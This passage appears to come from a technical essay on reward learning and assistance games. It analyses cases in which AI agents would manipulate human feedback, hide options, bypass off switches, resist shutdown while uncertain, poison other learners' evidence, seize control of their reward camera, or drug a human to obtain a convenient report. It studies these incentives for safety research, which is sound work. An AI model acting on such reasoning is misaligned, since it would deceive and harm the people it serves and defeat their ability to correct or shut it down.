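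A channel doesn't help with the remaining motive, which comes from human error. A human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only says which setting is better. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. With the manual, her expected reward is

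½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth its average of 4, and expects

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

The manual hurts her when it reveals that little is at stake, because she then picks the wrong setting 27% of the time, compared with less than 2% with the summary. The calculation doesn't include the manual's length, so the result depends on people being more careless when they know the stakes are low. It also depends on β. Below about 0.77, the manual is better, because she then makes errors often whatever the stakes, and the manual helps her most when errors would do the most harm. For every positive β, though, Emmons and colleagues can construct a game in which the assistant should interfere.

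Emmons and colleagues also ran an experiment to measure the trade-off between passing on information and destroying it. The human picks one of five products. Each has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human can see one quality of every product, and the assistant can see the other quality of some of them. The assistant can only hide products, and it does best to hide those with the lowest expected value for the quality it can observe. They simulated 30,000 rounds for each setting, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100.

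When the assistant could see two products' qualities and the human chose almost at random, it did best to hide four products and so make the choice itself. With a more reliable human, hiding too many destroyed useful information. When the assistant had no private information, each further product it hid lowered the reward, and the more it could see, the more it paid to hide. For a human at either extreme, the average rewards can be calculated exactly from the rules:

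| Products hidden | Random human, assistant sees 2 | Perfect human, assistant sees 0 | Perfect human, assistant sees 2 | Perfect human, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

A "perfect" human here always picks the product with the highest quality she can see. Even with her, an assistant that sees two qualities should hide one product, though doing so gains only 0.02.

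None of these is a motive to steer learning. In the software list and the manual, θ has only one possible value, so the assistant has nothing to learn about the reward. In the cluster, the assistant misleads the human about her options so that her choice reveals more about θ, which is the motive that Claim 4 allows.

### Off switches and private information

In the basic off-switch game, a robot always does at least as well by waiting for a rational human, who knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the assistant know things that the human doesn't. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has written code that is equally likely to suit the old version or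 the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code pays as follows, and not running it pays 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human decides without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1. The optimal assistant instead runs legacy code without asking, and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. When asked, she makes the same choices as before, and the expected payoff rises to ½ × (3 − 1)/2 + ½ × (0 + 5)/2 = 1.75.

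Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human knows, or if it can first tell her everything it has seen. Between those cases, giving the human more information or letting the assistant send slightly longer messages can make the assistant defer less. In an example with three operating systems, the assistant always defers when the human sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the full number, the best achievable payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but to reach it the assistant must run one type of code without asking. These effects persist even when the human ignores what the assistant's request implies.

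Both players in this game already know what the human wants, so bypassing the switch can't steer the learning. By construction, it also serves the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues still think the bypass matters, because the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Several learners

The cases so far involve one assistant serving one human. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers two human–assistant pairs that want different things. In its example, two people disagree about how much to make of two vaccines. Each tells their own assistant what they prefer, and the assistants then make the vaccines. One assistant can poison the other assistant's human, who then gives no feedback.

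Suppose the poisoner's human wants everyone to make the first vaccine. The other assistant starts out 60% confident that its own human wants the first vaccine too. If that human speaks, the assistant makes the first vaccine 60% of the time. If the human is silent, the assistant follows its best guess and makes the first vaccine every time, so the poisoner might have a motive to silence that human.

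Forcing the victim into silence changes how their assistant behaves, even if the assistant has a perfect model, knows that someone forced the silence, and keeps its belief at exactly 60%. The resulting loss of evidence can raise someone else's expected reward, though worse evidence never raises the learner's own.

The motive to poison another learner's evidence is the closest to steering of those that remain when θ is fixed. It doesn't meet the definition, because the poisoner's own learning is unaffected, but the poisoner still interferes with evidence to influence what the other learner does.

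The post's proposed remedy is a *shared value prior*, an assumption built into each assistant that all humans want similar things. The other human's choices then become evidence about what the assistant's own human wants, and an assistant that silences that person loses the evidence. The post acknowledges that the assumption may be false, that the assistant might interrogate the other human instead, and that influence may be worth more to it than evidence. A commenter adds that with many humans, an assistant could learn from some and poison the rest. The post also proves that if a manipulator could make people behave in any way it liked, and didn't care which person behaved in which way, nobody could learn anything about those people's preferences from their behaviour. This holds even if the manipulator never acts, as long as observers can't tell whether it has.

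The remedy also becomes less effective as an assistant learns about its own human, because it can then learn less from anyone else. A commenter on the post predicts that the assistant will then start to manipulate them.

### Fully updated deference

The same thing can happen with a single human. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about θ cannot make a machine accept being switched off, because the machine can resolve the uncertainty itself and then has no further reason to defer to the human. This objection is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

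Suppose an AI has three equally likely theories of what people want, and acting on a theory is worth 10 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Its programmers try to switch it off. If it acts on its best guess, the expected value is about 3.3. If it lets them switch it off, they will pursue their real goal less efficiently, for a value of 6. Between those two options, it accepts shutdown. But it could also stay on, find out which theory is right and then act, for a value of perhaps 9 after accounting for the effort of learning. Because this is better than shutdown, an AI that anticipates it will resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

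The basic off-switch game leaves out this option because it covers a single decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer sequences to future work. An agent may also have sources of information other than the human at the switch, so *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture" and also depends on how well calibrated the agent is.

The LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that the caution in the off-switch argument comes from the agent expecting to learn more. An agent that is very unsure which utility function is right, but expects no more evidence, acts as though it had one known utility function, the probability-weighted average of the candidates. The post measures expected learning by how far the agent expects its beliefs to move over the next m steps, and notes that this quantity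 soon falls towards zero.

The main reply is that a learner with a correct posterior does no harm by refusing. In the example, the human gets 9 instead of 6 by their own standard. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion describes such a system as "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it does what people want but won't let them correct it. Its knowledge need not be perfect. A household robot, for example, can be useful without knowing the best possible cleaning schedule. Russell similarly argues that if the AI's final utility function were slightly wrong, but maximising it still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts.

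Russell also doubts that the AI would resist. "Keep observing" is an action, and people might object to it, for instance if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain what they would decide, it has a reason, under the off-switch argument, to ask them about continuing to observe too. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain.

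If θ is fixed and the model is correct, the reply seems right to me about expected value, but it makes the human's safety depend entirely on θ.

Once a learner has finished learning, it gains nothing from keeping its evidence clean. The kitchen robot's only reason independent of θ for leaving the tea within reach was that it might learn something, and it has nothing left to learn. Only the content of θ now limits how the robot influences the human, though this influence isn't steering, because the learning is over.

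Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the posterior would be correct. Russell says that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the true one. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle far from human values. He adds that even a perfect rule would not make the machine correctable, so if its designers had left out one line of code, the machine would not let them add it.

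## When the true reward is defined by what gets observed

The argument for a fixed reward assumes that the score depends on θ, whatever the human says. A designer can write down a hidden θ and still break this premise. Suppose the designer of the kitchen robot defines θ as "the drink the human names when the robot asks her". Neither drink is correct until she answers, and the robot chooses when and how to ask, so "the true reward" is only a name for a function of the robot's observations. The process still looks like learning a fact, because the robot starts with a prior over θ and her answer removes all doubt.

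In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that some writers treat the reward function and the signal the agent receives as the same thing, while others treat the signal as limited, and perhaps distorted, information about a true reward function. Both groups say the agent learns the reward function, so that phrase alone doesn't show whether a writer assumes a true reward separate from the signal.

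### One rule and three priors

The career example from Armstrong and colleagues, in which a child accepts the first parent's answer, shows how much depends on this. Write R_B for the banker reward of 10 and R_D for the doctor reward of 1. There are four possible worlds, labelled by what the mother would say and then what the father would say: BB, BD, DB and DD. Three priors over these worlds give three kinds of learning process:

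| Prior over worlds | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Certainly BD | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by the probability the learning process assigns to each. The process is unriggable if, from every point in play, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy. Under the first two priors, this expected value is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks. Under the third, it is R_B if the child asks the mother and R_D if the child asks the father.

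The second prior passes this test, but it is inconsistent with any fixed fact about the right career. If there were such a fact, each world would have its own odds of banker being correct. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell BB from BD but is certain that banker is correct, so banker must be correct in BD. A child who hears "doctor" from the father can't tell BD from DD but is certain that doctor is correct, so doctor must also be correct in BD, which is a contradiction. In BD, the child's choice of parent determines the career, just as it does under the third prior. This doesn't show up in the average because asking the mother leads to banking in BD and to medicine in DB, and the two worlds are equally likely.

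This is why Armstrong's earlier "conservation of expected ethics" had to hold both on average and conditional on any fact. Conditional on the parents disagreeing in a particular way, the choice of parent changes the expected reward function.

### Reversing a goal without shifting the average

In the career example, an agent with the second prior gains nothing by choosing one parent over the other. A chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows how an agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays White, and its reward is 1 if White wins. If the coin lands tails, the agent plays Black, and its reward is 1 if Black wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two rewards but not the sides.

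The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with each reward whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But after pressing the switch, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins. If it would win 60% of its games by trying and can lose 99% of them on purpose, pressing the switch raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.99, because the switch pairs each reward with the circumstances in which that reward is easiest to earn.

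A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother costs 1 under either reward. Asking the mother yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. Yet this choice scores 1 lower than asking the father under both the banker reward and the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling, which replaces the reward functions but keeps the learning rule's structure.

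### Rewards from a world without the agent

A general method can make any of these processes uninfluenceable. In the earlier envelope example, an agent can manipulate a reward that someone will write in an hour, but not one that someone wrote an hour ago. Armstrong and colleagues add a third instruction: maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

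The construction starts with any learning process ρ and a *default policy* π, which the agent need not follow. For each environment μ, the designer takes the histories that π would produce and the rewards that ρ would learn from them:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't affect which reward is correct. They only affect what the agent finds out about μ. If the default is to ask the mother, the correct career is whatever the mother would say, even if the child asks the father.

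Armstrong and colleagues compared this *counterfactual* agent with a *standard* agent that follows the child's original rule. They used a grid four squares wide and three high. Money lies directly above the starting square and a stethoscope directly below it. The father is one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker reward, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and every move subtracts 0.1. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or a wall, or after ten moves. Until the standard agent asks someone, its rule gives each reward a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

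Both agents learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates from repeated trials how much reward each action leads to. The experimenters ran it 1,000 times for each set-up, with the agent exploring at a rate of 10%. The values of the policies it converged on were:

| What the agent believes about the parents | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
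|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both say "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent asks the mother a pointless question. It can predict that she will say "banker", but under its rule only answers it has heard count. So it walks two squares to her, two squares back and one up to the money, incurring a penalty of 0.5 for the five moves. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

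In the second row, the standard agent refuses to ask. Either parent would say "doctor", and the agent could then get a reward of at most 1. If it takes the money without asking, it scores ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, although by the mother's answer the money is worthless and the move loses 0.1. This is the same failure as in Cake or Death, where the agent avoided an answer it could already predict.

In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Visiting him and then fetching the right object takes three moves instead of five, so the agent expects ½ × 9.7 + ½ × 0.7 = 5.2. Judged by the mother's answer, it gets 9.7 in a quarter of cases, 0.7 in another quarter, and −0.3 in the half where the parents disagree, for an average of 2.45. Taking the money without asking would have been worth 4.9 by that standard.

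These values can all be worked out by hand, but training shows that an ordinary learning algorithm learns the same behaviour. The experimenters chose the mother's answer as the standard, so the experiment doesn't show that the counterfactual agent is right about which career to follow. If the default had been to ask the father, the visits to him in the third row would have been correct and worth 5.2.

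The counterfactual method leaves the choice of default open, and a poor default produces a fixed but wrong reward. Suppose the default is to ask the leading question in the earlier example of an easy reward and a hard one. The agent's real actions can't change the correct reward, but the method records "easy" as the true wish of anyone who wanted the hard thing and gave in to the question.

The agent also has to know what would have happened under the default. In the grid, it can find out by visiting the mother. In the envelope example, it has to estimate what people would have written if it had never been switched on, and nobody can observe that to check the estimate. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a rule such as "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the machine can apply to the physical world.

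An uninfluenceable learning process also gives designers less flexibility. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. With an uninfluenceable one, designers have to settle a lot in advance. If they leave something out of the default, the agent has no reason to treat their later objections as changing its goal.

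### Any unriggable process can be redescribed

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, with a suitable set of environments and a prior over them, that makes the same predictions about observations and gives the same average reward function after every complete history (Theorem 4). An agent that maximises expected reward responds only to that average, so both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour. This result makes it harder to tell whether a latent reward is a real fact about people.

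For the child who thinks all four worlds are equally likely, they give this redescription:

| World | "True" reward |
|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D |
| BD or DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D |
| DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B |

If the mother says "banker", the world is equally likely to be BB or BD. The average of their rewards is ½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B, as the child's rule requires. The other three answers work out the same way. This avoids the earlier contradiction because only the average has to match, and the child no longer has to be certain of any single reward function.

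The child is now formally a Bayesian learner with a fixed latent reward, but that reward is odd. In the grid, if both parents would say "banker", the "true" reward gives 15 for the money and deducts 0.5 for the stethoscope, before any penalty for moving, even though neither parent said anything about penalising medicine.

Redescriptions don't always need odd rewards, and the chess agent that throws its games has a simpler one. Suppose a random draw fixes in advance, with equal probability, whether the agent should want White or Black to win. If the agent leaves the switch alone, the coin assigns it that side. If it presses the switch, the coin lands the other way and assigns it the opposite side. The agent still sees heads half the time in either case, and it has the same reward as before after each combination of switch and coin. The reward never changes, and pressing the switch only changes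 which side the agent has to play.

Nobody setting up the chess match would accept this description, because the switch was supposed to swap the rewards without affecting the coin. But the agent flips the coin only once and never sees how it would have landed if the agent had chosen differently, so the two descriptions match on everything the agent can observe.

Including a latent variable in the model therefore doesn't show that the designer has captured what people want. An assistance game with θ drawn before play satisfies the mathematical conditions even if θ stands for something absurd. To show that θ is the intended quantity, the designer has to make an argument about the people involved, explaining, for example, why their answers depend on their preferences and what would have made those answers different. Neither the agent's behaviour nor the consistency of its beliefs can show that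 θ is the right quantity.

### The message and what it refers to

Even if people have a fixed wish, an agent may reach the wrong conclusion about what their signals mean. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent which learns its goal from observations can never separate a message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward when something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this, because the agent only learns that something pleased people when it receives the reward.

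The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers have specified the goal correctly. The agent has two hypotheses about its reward. It could come from the number on the box, which Cohen calls the *distal* model, or from the number the camera sees, which he calls the *proximal* model.

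The number on the box and the number the camera sees have always matched, so both hypotheses give the past data the same probability. Under Bayes' rule, collecting more such data leaves their relative odds where the prior set them. To test the hypotheses, the agent can put paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment could refute the other hypothesis instead, because the agent sees the box's display only through the camera.

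From then on, the agent does best by making sure the camera sees a 1 for as long as possible. More energy can always reduce the remaining risk that an asteroid or a person interferes with the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion:

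- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- Its prior does not favour the distal model overwhelmingly.
- Testing the two models costs it little.
- Its available actions include some way to gain enough power to secure its reward.
- It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

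The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper, and the last two make it catastrophic. Cohen presents them as plausible defaults and has designed agents that violate some of them.

The assumption about the prior matters most for a value learner, and Cohen agrees that it sometimes fails. For a program that only plays chess, "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory involving the Earth, a computer and a physical reward channel, so the program would never test the second theory. But an agent that already has to model cameras and computers to do its job can add the proximal model with little extra complexity.

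One of the hosts asks whether designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that they would have to tell it through another signal, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is slightly more complex but still fits all the data. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether enough of these complications could stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all.

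Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it gives the proximal model a probability of only 0.1%, the box usually shows 0.6, and a test forfeits one step's reward. If the proximal model is true, controlling the camera raises every later reward from 0.6 to 1. The expected gain from testing is 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 per remaining step, which exceeds the lost 0.6 if more than 1,500 steps remain. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would not run the test. This is why Cohen considers short-sighted agents safer. He also proposes sealing the agent in a room with its operator and ending each episode before the operator leaves, so that the agent never cares about a time when it could affect the outside world.

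The hosts put a different objection to Cohen, from Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward in training selects some behaviours over others, but the resulting agent doesn't necessarily want reward. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games can succeed only if it treats some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. Such an agent can interfere with that observation, whatever we call its motive.

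This reply shows that a capable agent needs evidence about its goal, but not that it would want to fake that evidence. The assistant in an assistance game also treats what it observes as evidence about its goal, and it gains nothing from a fake answer. Cohen's conclusion follows only if the agent takes seriously the possibility that its goal is the evidence itself. If every candidate θ concerns which drink the woman gets, no observation can persuade the robot that its goal is to hear the word "coffee".

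But if the candidate rewards only concern drinks, the robot also has no reason to be gentle when it questions her. To have that reason, it needs candidates that cover what happens to people and what they do, and these can include a reward for getting her to say she is satisfied.

The human model helps somewhat here. If she valued the act of saying "satisfied", she would say it all the time, so saying it only after a good cup of coffee is evidence that she values the coffee. An agent that sees only a reward signal, with no account of why anyone sends it, can't reason this way. However, the inference depends on how well the assistant models why people say what they say, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne list inverse reinforcement learning among the remedies they have concerns about.

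*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a related limit for agents that do maximise a single stream of reward. If such an agent can permanently replace its later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward, no single reward function can guarantee that it is *corrigible*. A corrigible agent accepts shutdown, neither prevents nor provokes it, builds successors that also accept it, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate utilities and ranks deference to people above the task. If designers have to learn those utilities from data, the risk is that they learn them inaccurately.

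### Corrupted signals

Designers could try to avoid this by keeping the true reward strictly separate from the signal, so that the agent uses the signal only as evidence and has no incentive to tamper with it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study how well such an agent can perform. In each state s there is a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent observes R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), where the corruption function C_s can change the value. One of their examples is a house robot that gets the maximum observed reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

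Without assumptions about the corruption, the agent can't learn the true reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any world, there is another in which every true reward Ṙ(s) becomes 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, so the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Its worst-case *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the truth, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. Even if the robot suspects the shower reward, it can't rule out that this reward is accurate and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

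Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that the number of corrupt states is limited, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high true reward are common. An agent that uses observed reward purely as evidence can still do almost as badly as possible, and no better than one that maximises observed reward. With ten states open to corruption, it can lose 0.9 per step in the long run, out of a maximum of 1. After exploring, it settles in the state whose observed reward suggests the highest true reward. But in another world that the agent cannot distinguish from this one, that state is corrupt and has almost no true reward.

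This result concerns the worst world in a set. If corruption is rare and the agent's prior reflects that, the agent can still do well on average. Choosing partly at random also limits the loss. In the same easy setting, an agent that visits every state and then picks at random among those with high observed reward loses at most about 0.06 per step if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt.

Better evidence can solve the problem completely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so no other observation can contradict a falsely high reward in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* when the agent can learn about one state while in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. If at most q states give corrupt feedback, the agent can learn the true reward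 of any state it can observe from a state known to be safe. It can also learn the true reward of any state it can observe from more than 2q states, because most of those observations must be correct.

Safety researchers disagreed at the time about whether assistants in CIRL were vulnerable to corruption. Some argued that they were safe because they have no incentive to corrupt their evidence. Others argued that they were as vulnerable as ordinary reward learners, because they too observe only a function of the true reward. Everitt and colleagues put CIRL in between. A human's action shows which nearby states the human prefers, so it carries information about states other than the present one. But it may carry none about distant states, and a given state may be observable from too few others for a majority vote. They conclude that neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor CIRL is likely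 to solve the problem of faulty sensors completely. They expect more from stories, which can describe any state from almost any other, and from careful human evaluations given to the agent in a safe laboratory. Agents that combine several sources are likely to be safest.

Their example of a CIRL failure has two states. The assistant can move to either one, or let the human's action influence what happens. In the second state, it always sees the human choose to stay, yet half the time they end up leaving. One explanation is that the human wants to stay and succeeds only half the time. Another is that the human wants to leave, succeeds half the time, and a faulty sensor misreports the choice. The human's action has no effect in the first state, so the assistant can't check its interpretation there. If it considers working sensors more likely than faulty ones, it stays in the second state permanently,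 which is the worst possible outcome for a human who wants to leave.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that highly intelligent CIRL agents may be prone to *wireheading*, their term for an agent hijacking its own reward channel, because they may find corrupt states in which all the evidence points to a very high reward. They add that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reward learners, since the example is much more contrived than the equivalent one for those learners. The assistant also has a different motive, because it stays near the faulty sensor in the belief that the human wants to be there. If it found out about the fault, it would have a reason to leave.

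## Whether a wrong human model creates a motive to manipulate

The assistant that stayed beside a faulty sensor had misread the human, but it gained nothing from the misreading. A wrong human model can mislead an assistant in the same way even when every sensor works. In September 2016, researchers argued in the comments under Stuart Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* about whether such a model can also give the assistant a reason to bring about the behaviour that misleads it.

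### The disputed claim

Armstrong objects that inverse reinforcement learning and CIRL lack an adequate model of people. In CIRL, the human knows the reward, and attempts to add human error have been very simple. An assistant could therefore fit a terrible model to real behaviour, such as one that treats the hypothalamus as the person and the rest of the brain as complicated noise. Building a better model would mean settling questions that people haven't settled, such as what to do when someone's choices contradict their stated wishes. Several commenters accepted these points. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, doubted that anyone would build a good enough model.

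They objected to the further claim that a poor human model should also make the assistant manipulative. Armstrong argues that if the assistant treats the human as perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate what the human does, it can force the human to confirm, in words or actions, that some easy reward is correct. He thinks giving the assistant a range of human models wouldn't help, because it would manipulate its choice among them for the same purpose.

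Christiano replied with an example of a badly wrong model. The designer has specified that if people ever say they like death, they really do, and the AI can easily cause someone to say so. With the numbers from Armstrong's Cake or Death, the agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it starts out evenly split between the two goals. In reality, everyone it pressures says "death". But in its model people say "death" only if that is what they want, so it expects to hear "death" half the time, with or without pressure. It expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 either way, so it expects to gain nothing from the pressure.

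The reasoning applies to any Bayesian agent with a single model. If the agent believes what a pressured person says, it doesn't see that the pressure produced the words, so it has no reason to apply pressure in order to produce them. Christiano wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior", but he allowed two exceptions. A designer could write the rule for updating on observations by hand, instead of deriving it from a model of how people's values lead to what they say, or could place the human's values causally downstream of the agent's actions.

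Earlier in the exchange, Armstrong described a delivery robot that is rewarded for home delivery if "the human says home delivery, if asked". Going to the office takes more energy, so the robot forces the human to say "home". The robot can cause the statement that defines its reward, so this example falls under the exceptions Christiano later named. Christiano had called a learning process unbiased when no sequence of actions changes its expected belief. Armstrong was right on the smaller point that a process can pass this test and still be open to manipulation, like the chess agent that swaps its rewards before the coin flip. Christiano's causal condition, that the agent's actions don't affect the values, does exclude such cases.

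The agent must also score its plans by the beliefs it will hold later, as in the repair to Cake or Death. An essay on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes another delivery robot, which instead scores its plans by the reward that now seems most likely. This robot would take an inefficient detour to avoid a customer who might correct it.

The essay recommends one joint distribution over the robot's observations and the customer's utility function, and adds that every value learner already has one, explicitly or implicitly. A joint distribution also answers Armstrong's worry about agents with many human models. Armstrong fears that a manipulative learner would dismiss inconvenient behaviour as bias by using concepts such as *alief*, an automatic attitude that resembles a belief. For example, someone on a transparent balcony may believe they are safe but alieve that they are in danger.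 But if the agent has a prior over pairs of a reward and an account of human psychology, and also uses that prior to forecast behaviour, then the probability it expects to give each pair later equals its prior probability. It therefore can't expect to gain by making the evidence favour a convenient psychology. According to one commenter, Dylan Hadfield-Menell was planning work on joint hypotheses like these.

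### Taylor's heroin example

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gave a concrete example of the argument. An assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a human likes heroin. Giving heroin to a human who likes it is worth +5, giving it to one who dislikes it is worth −5, and withholding it is worth 0. In either case, the human then says whether they like heroin, and the assistant's human model assumes they are right 80% of the time. The model is wrong, because anyone who has had the drug will say they like it.

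The assistant values administering the drug at 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so it declines. It also expects no advantage from what the human would say afterwards. By its model, a drugged human says "I like it" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Hearing this would raise its belief that the human likes heroin to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, and hearing the opposite would lower it to 0.08/0.56, or about 14%. Weighted by probability, these average 0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.40, the belief it started with. It expects the same reports, and the same information, if it withholds the drug.

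The wrong model can still do harm if the human has already had the drug for another reason. Suppose a hospital gave the human an opioid before the assistant arrived. The human says "I like it", the assistant's belief rises to 73%, and another dose now seems worth 0.727 × 5 − 0.273 × 5 = +2.27. Taylor agreed that an AI would draw the wrong conclusion in a case like this, but argued that it would not foresee the conclusion and give the first dose in order to reach it.

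This depends on the assistant in the example expecting drugged and sober humans to be equally truthful. Suppose it instead believes that drugged humans always tell the truth, and it must later decide whether to arrange a long supply of heroin, worth +50 to a human who likes it and −50 to one who doesn't. With a sober report, it expects to arrange the supply 44% of the time and to be right in 73% of those cases, for an expected value of 10. With a drugged report, which it considers perfectly reliable, it expects 0.4 × 50 = 20, minus 1 for the test dose, so it injects the human to find out. In fact, every drugged human says "I like it", the assistant arranges a supply for all of them, and the real average is −1 + 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 = −11.

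A wrong human model can therefore give a single-model Bayesian agent a motive to manipulate people. The agent is still seeking better information, as Claim 4 permits, but the wrong model leads it to act in a way that destroys information. The assistant would have been equally satisfied with "I don't like it", so it isn't steering, and the example doesn't contradict Christiano's claim about steering.

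### An agent with two models

To find out what Armstrong had in mind, Taylor wrote down an agent that would behave as he described. It has a forecasting model P, which is good at predicting what people do, and a separate value model Q, which it uses to interpret what they did. For an action a and a possible report r, its score is

score(a) = Σᵣ P(r | a) Σ_U Q(U | r, a) U(a)

where the inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions U. The agent uses P to work out what it will hear, Q to work out what it will then believe, and that later belief to judge the action.

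Give this agent the value model from the heroin example, and a forecasting model that is certain a drugged human will say "I like it". If it injects the human, it knows it will hear those words and will end up 73% confident that the human likes heroin. Injecting therefore scores +2.27, and withholding the drug scores 0, so it injects. Its expected final belief has moved from 40% to 73%, which can't happen when forecasts and interpretations come from one model. The motive grows with the forecast:

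| Forecast that a drugged human says "I like it" | Expected final belief that the human likes heroin | Score for injecting |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, as the value model predicts | 40% | −1.00 |
| 61% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 61% | +1.10 |
| 100% | 73% | +2.27 |

In this example, the agent behaves worse as it gets better at predicting people. A less accurate agent that relied on the value model to predict how people respond would leave the human alone.

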